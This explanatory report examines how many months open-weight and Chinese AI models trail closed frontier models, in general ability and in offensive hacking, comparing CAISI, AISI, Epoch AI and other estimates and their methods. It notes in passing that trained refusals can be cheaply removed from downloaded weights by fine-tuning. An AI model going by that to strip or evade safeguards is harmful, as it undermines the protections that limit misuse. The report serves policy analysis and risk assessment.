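# How long other developers take to match a leading AI model, and how much time that gives regulators

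## What it means for one AI model to match another

When a company releases an AI model with new abilities, other developers usually release models with similar abilities some weeks or months later, and some of them publish their models for anyone to download. Governments care how long this takes because a company can monitor and restrict how people use a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can do that once the model is on other people's computers. Research groups, government institutes and forecasters now estimate the delay regularly, and their estimates for a single model can range from two to eight months. They disagree partly because "behind" and "match" each have several meanings, and the delay can be very different depending on which meaning is used.

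### Closed and open-weight models

In this report, an AI model is a program that produces text, code or other output in response to a request. Its behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), a long list of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Training is the expensive part, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability that any developer has reached at a given date. The frontier models of 2024 are now far behind the frontier.

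People can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service. This may be a chat application or an interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it a little further for a particular job) without giving them the weights. The developer can see the requests, block some of them, ban a user, change the model overnight or withdraw it.

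An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, such as Meta's Llama models or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models usually aren't "open source", though many people call them that, since open-source software comes with what others need to rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the recipe for the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

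With open weights, an organisation can run a model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a local language or a specialised task, and rely on it staying the same. Some safety research is impossible without access to the weights.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. The safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks are refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and bans on users. Most of these run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. The trained refusals do come with the weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as requiring minimal cost and effort. If the developer later discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch.

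Taking down a model's files helps only a little. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. Licences are even less effective. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military use, yet in 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old version of it.

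### Matching a model and reproducing it

Judging whether one model matches another requires choosing a measure. The usual choice is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which models receive scores. Benchmarks range from school mathematics problems to long programming jobs. A benchmark is private if its makers keep the tasks from developers, who could otherwise train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer show which is better.

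The lag is the time between the release of one model and the release of another developer's model that performs as well on a stated measure. The lag depends on the measure chosen. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran a set of benchmarks on which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, may come out ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because benchmarks don't fully reflect real tasks.

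A developer can match a model's performance without reproducing the model, by using any design and data that work. Reproducing a model means training a new one to the same design and getting the same results, which is hard when the original developer keeps its code and data private. OpenAI made GPT-3 public in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, about seven months later without trying to copy GPT-3. Meta did try to replicate GPT-3, and its OPT-175B appeared only in May 2022, about 23 months after the original. Meta's success was debatable, because OPT-175B came within about 2% of GPT-3's average accuracy on 14 benchmarks but later looked considerably weaker in general use.

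For someone worried about misuse, the important event is one model matching another's abilities. If a model can help an attacker break into a computer network, it matters little whether its developer copied an earlier model's design or developed the ability independently.

The definition refers to releases because outsiders can see release dates, but the public lag therefore depends on how long each developer waits to release its model as well as on how fast it works. DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 but announced it a year later, so an outside observer would have measured a lag of about a year and a half, although the technical delay was seven months. Leading companies also hold models back. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it.

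A developer that steals another developer's model weights gets the model without having to match or reproduce it, so any estimate of the lag would be irrelevant for that model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

### Three lags

Reports that one group of developers is "four months behind" another may refer to any of three comparisons.

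One kind of lag is the time a leading company takes to match another, as when Google matches OpenAI. This lag tends to be short, and the pace of releases gives a rough idea why. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average in the current period, in which models work as agents on long tasks, compared with every 213 days from 2022 to 2024. A gap between releases is not itself a lag, but with releases this frequent, a company is unlikely to lead alone for long. When one closed model matches another, the public gets a second service with its own safeguards. More companies then have to behave responsibly, but each can still monitor and withdraw its model.

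The lag from closed to open-weight models is different in kind, because once an open-weight model catches up, the ability is available without enforceable safeguards. Most published estimates are of this lag, and "lag" below refers to it unless otherwise specified.

The time Chinese developers take to match US ones is a lag between countries. It matters for export controls, military planning and treaties, and for determining which government could regulate the developer that catches up.

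The last two overlap heavily at present, since the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), reported that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers made the majority of the most popular open models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. This overlap makes it easy to confuse the two lags. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, but the technology site Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, presented that result as China's distance from "frontier US offerings".

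Chinese models and open-weight models lag the frontier by roughly the same amount today, but that may not last. Until about the middle of 2024, Chinese open-weight models were noticeably further behind than the best open-weight models from anywhere. The two lags could separate again if an American company published the weights of a leading model, or if Chinese developers started keeping their best models closed. American companies already publish some open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning author Raschka (2026), puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. Anyone who obeyed a ban on Chinese models would therefore still have open-weight models to use, but those models would be further behind the frontier.

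### Looking back and looking forward

Even after the measure and the two groups are chosen, the lag at a given date can mean two things. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 was the first open-weight model to reach scores that o1-preview had been the first closed model to reach.

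In January 2025, the best open-weight model was as good as the best closed models had been 4.3 months earlier. This is the backward-looking lag, dated to the follower's release. The forward-looking lag is dated to the leader's release and measures how long followers will take to match it. For open-weight developers matching o1-preview, the forward-looking lag from September 2024 was also 4.3 months, since it covers the same period, but nobody could know that until January.

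Regulators mostly want to know the forward-looking lag of today's best model, but analysts can measure only the backward-looking lag today. The two agree if leaders and followers both improve steadily, but they differ when a leader improves suddenly. Suppose that closed and open-weight models both gain two points a month on some benchmark and that open-weight models are eight points behind. The backward-looking lag is four months. Then a company releases a closed model that scores ten points higher than the previous best. The next day, the backward-looking lag is still four months, because closed models passed the current open-weight level four months ago. But open-weight models are now 18 points behind, and at their old pace they would need nine months to catch up. They may take less time if their developers speed up or find a shortcut.

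Averaging forward-looking lags can also understate the typical lag, because the average leaves out models that have not yet been matched. For example, two closed models might be released in the same month, with open-weight models matching one after three months and the other after ten. An analyst who calculates the average in the sixth month has only the first case and reports a lag of three months. Dating each lag by the follower's release avoids this bias, which is a good reason to prefer the backward-looking figure for tracking a trend, as long as nobody reads it as a forecast.

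The o1-preview example also shows how much the lag depends on the measure. Bengio and colleagues describe R1 as comparable to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues combined several benchmarks into one score, on which R1 was still 12.1 points short. By their measure, open-weight models closed the gap only with an updated version of R1 in May 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months, about twice as long as the lag to the original R1. The two figures differ because the shorter one is the time until an open-weight model first reached particular scores, while the longer one is the time until one matched the combined score.

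### Why regulators ask

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, gives the most practical reason for measuring the lag. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the gap a "preparation time". A dangerous ability normally appears first in a closed model. For a while, network defenders can use that model to strengthen their systems, while its developer limits what attackers can do with it. The period ends when the same ability becomes available without the same safeguards. AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, but warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that closed models such as Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. The figure therefore does not give defenders the forward-looking lag, which is the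 one they need.

Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos argued to TIME in November 2024 that the lag also affects whom a government should regulate. If open-weight models are far behind closed ones, officials can concentrate on closed models, because anything dangerous will appear there first and there is a company to deal with. If the gap is narrow, they also have to consider open-weight developers, and once an open-weight model is released, there is no central body to regulate.

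When Seger said this, the gap looked wide. TIME was reporting on a study by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, that found the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Its main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. That estimate is now out of date. R1 appeared two months after the article, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the lead of closed models at less than one year on prominent benchmarks. Even this estimate was probably cautious. The caption of a chart in their report, drawn from Epoch AI's data, gives the lag as approximately one year, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its running list of studies, includes an October 2025 estimate of around three months on average.

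## Measuring the lag across general abilities

When Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran it on eight benchmarks and compared it with American models. On problems from a mathematics competition, K2 Thinking scored 93% and OpenAI's GPT-5, then three months old, scored 92%. On a set of hacking exercises, K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. So K2 Thinking was at most three months behind in mathematics and more than three months behind in hacking. CAISI didn't attempt to estimate an overall lag.

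An analyst can get an overall figure by combining a model's benchmark results into one score and finding when closed models reached that score. CAISI and Epoch AI both do this now. In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months and Epoch AI about four. The analyst can also measure the lag on each benchmark separately and average the lags. That spring, lags measured separately were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

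### Item response theory

Averaging percentage scores is a poor way to combine benchmarks. Testers drop old benchmarks once models score near the maximum, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. The same gain in percentage points can also represent different amounts of progress. A model that improves from 94% to 99% eliminates five-sixths of its errors, while one that improves from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth.

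Schools have the same problem when they need to compare pupils who sat different exams. They use a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, because a question is hard if able pupils fail it, and a pupil is able if they pass hard questions. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. Two pupils who never sat the same exam can be placed on one scale, as long as other pupils or questions connect their exams. When the method is applied to AI, the models are the pupils and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

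In the simplest version, each task has a single parameter, its difficulty δ. If a model has ability θ, the probability p that it solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the odds are simply e^(θ − δ). If one model's ability is higher than another's by a fixed amount, its odds of success are higher by a fixed factor on every task, whether the task is easy or hard and whatever its subject.

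That is a strong assumption. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that, on this theory, it is surprising for a model to fail easy items while passing much harder ones. K2 Thinking is a mild case of uneven ability. Its odds of success were slightly better than GPT-5's in mathematics and about four times worse in hacking, so no single factor describes the difference between the two models. The statistical fit still produces a single factor, and its value depends on the mix of tasks and the weight each one gets.

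Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* The standard tools for fitting these models come from human testing, while AI data typically have fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may bunch together. CAISI's fit for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, covers 35 models, so it estimates each task's difficulty from at most 35 results.

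### CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro with open weights on 24 April 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the list in advance so that it could not pick benchmarks by their results. DeepSeek had no ready access to two of the test sets. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its makers show only to a few outside parties. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

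CAISI fitted the one-parameter formula to pooled results from 35 models, including V4 Pro, on 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking tasks, but pooling the results let CAISI use those to estimate the model's score on the full set.

Each domain has equal weight in the fit, and so does each benchmark within a domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks doesn't outweigh one with a few dozen. But equal weighting makes the result depend on how CAISI divides the domains. V4 Pro took one test of hacking, one of abstract reasoning and three of mathematics. Counting only the nine benchmarks it took, the hacking and abstract reasoning tests would each make up a fifth of the total, and each mathematics test a fifteenth. V4 Pro was far behind the best American model on the hacking and abstract reasoning tests and nearly level with it on the mathematics tests.

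Each model gets a score on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. An extra 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three, and an extra 400 multiplies them by ten. The tenfold figure appears in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times higher. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, which means that it succeeds about 93% of the time. The same calculation for other tasks gives:

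| If V4 Pro solves a task | Opus 4.6 solves it | GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 26% | 61% |
| 50% of the time | 76% | 93% |
| 90% of the time | 97% | 99% |

The same 460-point gap makes a large difference on hard tasks and almost none on easy ones, so someone who uses both models for routine work might not notice it.

These percentages apply to single tasks. The gap in a benchmark's overall score is usually smaller, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that both nearly always fail. On the hacking benchmark, for example, V4 Pro solved 32% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Sampling error matters less, since CAISI gives both scores a margin of 28 points either way, and if the two errors are independent, the 93% could be anything from about 92% to 95%.

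CAISI converts scores into months by plotting each model's score against its release date and fitting one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The American line is about eight months ahead. Comparing individual models gives a similar lag, since V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. This is a lag between countries, but it also serves as an estimate of the open-weight lag because V4 Pro is open-weight and was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

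This lag is backward-looking. GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro, and DeepSeek still had to gain 460 points to match it, roughly as many as American developers had gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks it chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results partly support this. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. But it solved only 44% of PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6, and 46% of the abstract puzzles, compared with 63%. The choice of tests can therefore change the estimated lag for one model from two months to eight. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek had an interest in making its model look good.

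Outsiders cannot fully check it, though, because the published description leaves out the scores of most of the 35 models and the exact rule for turning two trend lines into one number of months. In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method "in the near future". Its July assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute refers readers to earlier reports for the details, and no separate methodology paper seems to have followed by December.

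### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's capability index, a single score for a model's ability estimated from many benchmarks. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which placed models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. CAISI treats each task as an exam question, whereas Epoch AI treats each whole benchmark as one. Epoch AI can therefore use published benchmark scores without knowing which tasks a model solved.

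The formula has one more parameter than CAISI's. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C should score

σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (an earlier set of abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. On WeirdML it takes about 35 ECI points to get from 20% to 80%, and on ARC-AGI only about 13.

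The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results that are neither very low nor very high to get a score, since a result near 0% or 100% gives little information about the model's ability.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) found that the index correlates strongly (0.93) with ratings from Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. This is better evidence for the index as a whole than for the lag measured with it. Weak models are easy to tell from strong ones, so two measures can correlate highly over the full range while disagreeing about which of two leading models is ahead.

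Epoch AI used the index to calculate the average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each of those 148 days, it

1. took the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day,
2. looked back for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than this one, and
3. counted the days since then.

The average of the 148 counts was four months.

An ECI is an estimate and would have come out differently with slightly different benchmark results. To judge whether two models differed "significantly" in the second step, Epoch AI used a technique called the bootstrap. It drew a new set of scores at random from the real ones, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, then refitted the whole index. It repeated this many times, comparing the two models within each run so that an odd draw of benchmarks would affect both. If the open-weight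 model came out ahead in at least 5% of runs, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.

Under this rule, an open-weight model can lose in 94% of runs and still count as having caught up. The rule makes sense for deciding whether the data can tell two models apart, but it is lenient as a test of whether one is as good as the other. With fewer benchmark results, the runs would scatter more widely, so the open-weight model would count as matching more closed models, and the measured lag would shrink even though the model was no better.

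Epoch AI also reports that the lag rises from four months to six under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

The gap in points supports the longer figure. On an average day in the same period, the best open-weight model was 8 ECI points below the best model overall, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, 8 points take a little over six months, and the interval spans five and a half to nearly nine months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. For a reader who wants to know when open-weight models become as good as a given closed model, six months summarizes Epoch AI's data better than the four months in its headline.

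Even the stricter rule starts counting late. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November 2025. Epoch AI's procedure starts counting when the frontier moves beyond the open-weight model's level. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to do that, K2.6 was five months behind at release. But of these two closed models, K2.6 had matched only GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. The true lag is somewhere in between, because closed models improve in jumps and none scored exactly 151.6.

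In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and the gap at 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The study covered January 2023 to October 2025. It drew one line for the best closed models and one for the best open-weight models, then averaged the horizontal distance between them rather than measuring the lag day by day. It also counted near-ties as matches, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

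The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. Four months is well inside the October interval, and the method changed between the studies. The scores also changed because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 went from 139.6 in the October data to 142.2 in the later data, and OpenAI's o3 went from 144.2 to 147.3, though neither model had changed.

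An average over nearly three years also hides large swings in the gap. It closed at one point in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. It reopened that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

### Timing each score separately

Measuring lags on separate benchmarks avoids assuming that ability is a single quantity. The analyst takes one benchmark and sets score thresholds, usually every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold, such as 40%, is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. Each lag is one data point, dated to the open-weight model's release. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 is one such data point.

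Around May 2026, this method gave about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. Smoothed curves through the points showed open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The curves for the two groups had similar shapes, with the lag smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and growing after that. Because the groups share no benchmarks, this similarity is some evidence that the trend is real.

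A single open-weight release can be the first to pass several thresholds at once. Suppose V4 Pro had been the first open-weight model to pass every threshold from 15% to 40% on ARC-AGI-2. Closed models released in November 2025 were the first to pass the highest of these thresholds, which would give lags of about five months. But xAI's Grok 4 had passed 15% in July 2025, which would give a lag of more than nine months. The average therefore includes longer lags from lower thresholds, so it can exceed the lag at the open-weight model's own level. To limit this effect, the analysis counted each pair of models only once per benchmark.

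The main practical difficulty is that few benchmarks cover every important model. If the first open-weight model that could have passed a threshold never took the test, the measured lag extends until another one passes. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore reviewed each threshold and excluded those where it judged that an untested model would probably have changed the result. Its human supervisors overruled it in some cases, always to restore a data point. Someone else could reasonably make different choices, and with 110 data points spread over several years, a few recent ones can shift the current estimate.

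The scores also vary in quality. For six of the 17 benchmarks, a single independent tester ran all the models under the same conditions. For four others, including the old standards GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions), many scores came from developers or from other people's submissions. The first model to pass a threshold has also often been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early by luck and makes the lag look longer.

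None of this accounts for the most important result, which is that the lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. This suggests that any estimate based only on public benchmarks, which make up most of the ECI, is likely to be too short.

Cloutier and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and combine a different set of benchmarks for each. They find that with each new era, open-weight models took half as long as before to catch up with the era's first closed model. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, compared with the 8.5 months that R1 and its update needed to match o1-preview. But GPT-5.2, released within three weeks of Opus 4.5, scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If the era had started with GPT-5.2,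 the time would have fallen by less than a third. The trend is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers only three eras and depends on which model is chosen as the starting point.

### Estimates since the summer of 2026

All three spring estimates predate Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to release with open weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old, in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's main model until June. These rankings measure user preference and can't be converted directly into months of lag.

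Two estimates of the lag in general ability have appeared since September. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, as Tom's Hardware explained, is based on data from the research group METR. The data, which run to 1 September, show how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before a model fails half of its attempts. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the result is close to Epoch AI's.

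The most recent estimate, from 3 December, is by Raschka, who used the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis because it keeps one scale throughout. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is unsuitable for comparisons over time. It has had three named versions since 2024, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found at least five further changes of scale without a change of name. After such changes, the same models typically scored between 56% and 88% of their previous scores.

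For each major open-weight model, Raschka took the day its weights became public and counted back to the first day on which a closed model had an equal or higher score:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

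There's no steady trend in these figures, but they suggest that Moonshot's latest models were about two to three months behind the frontier on release, which is closer than the spring estimates implied.

However, these lags are at the short end because of how they are measured. Like Epoch AI, Raschka starts counting when a closed model first reaches or exceeds the open-weight model's level, but Raschka stops on the day the open-weight model is released, when the lag is shortest. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Epoch AI's average includes this waiting time.

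The gap in points again indicates a longer lag. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and K3.1 Pro scored 337. Fable 5 had already reached Ergo's score of 323 in early June, so closed models gained at most 45 points over the next six months. At that pace, the 31 points between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 represent at least four months of progress.

CAISI hasn't published an estimate of the general lag for K3 or K3.1 Pro. Its joint assessment with the UK institute covered only hacking, where K3 was well below the best American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar shortfall for GLM-5.3, another leading open-weight model. So no government body has yet checked whether K3.1 Pro would come as close to the frontier on tests that Moonshot has never seen.

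## Measuring the lag in hacking and biology

Governments worry most about a few AI abilities, above all those that would help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. The general lag is a poor guide to the lag in these abilities, because a general score also covers mathematics, science questions and everyday programming. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that nearly all of the AI companies' published safety policies set separate thresholds for hacking and for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, but these stop mattering much once an open-weight model has the same ability. The lag in that ability determines when this happens.

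In 2026, several groups estimated the lag in hacking, and most of their figures fall between four and seven months. None of these studies estimates the lag in biology, which is harder to test.

### GLM-5.2's two lags

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

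CAISI calculated both figures with item response theory, but only hacking benchmarks counted towards the hacking score. In ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and tries to write a program that exploits each one. There are 16 markers of progress, from triggering a crash to taking full control, and the score is the percentage of markers that the model reaches. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a training site at Arizona State University, with no credit for partial progress. CAISI also used results from two older benchmarks, which connect the newest models to earlier ones.

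These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 did as well in mathematics as models that scored up to 2.7 times as high as it did on ExploitBench. Part of the longer general lag probably comes from PortBench, the private benchmark on which V4 Pro also did badly. GLM-5.2 did no better there than V4 Pro, which was two months older, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. On the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by about seven points.

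The two-month difference between the lags is a rough figure. CAISI names the closed model that most resembles GLM-5.2, and leading companies release a new model every couple of months, so the difference amounts to about one release. It is still reasonable to conclude that the lag in hacking can be shorter than the general lag.

### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro at about the same time. It measured their skill at short, self-contained problems separately from their ability to carry out a long attack without help.

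For the short problems, it used 70 of the 96 tasks in its suite, chosen to allow comparison with older models. They cover skills such as finding flaws in programs, analysing software without its source code and breaking weak encryption. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of hacking, 25 need roughly one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt.

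GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. It performed similarly to those two models at all four levels of difficulty, but the hardest level has only eight tasks, so the comparison is least precise for the most dangerous skills. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models still matched the same older models when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

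AISI and CAISI both found, using different tasks, that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, so the four-month estimate of the lag on short tasks is one of the better supported for any ability.

The long attack has 32 steps, which a model must complete in order, and takes place in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading model in hacking even then.

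The "4 to 7 months" in AISI's headline is thus the lag of GLM-5.2 alone, which was four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on the long attack. V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the long attack.

AISI treats the simulated network as weaker evidence than its many short tasks because it has few such networks. It also can't tell from the runs whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The cause makes no difference to defenders today, but it matters for future models. Developers are working hard on long tasks of every kind, so a model that only loses track of long plans could improve at hacking without any training in it.

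In AISI's earlier tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI ran those tests internally and has published only the range, so outsiders can't check how comparable they are to the later ones. Still, the drop is large enough that the lag seems likely to have narrowed somewhat. AISI says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

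GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, but no open-weight model in the study had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, both from April. AISI therefore warned against using its figure to predict whether open-weight models will match those two models.

### Equal tokens and equal money

Testers usually give the models they compare the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money, and open-weight models are much cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost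 $0.28.

An attacker could therefore make about 71 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, but the extra runs help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research. Lyptus used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts to apply METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The study found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, and that this task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Since the lag equals one doubling time, the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

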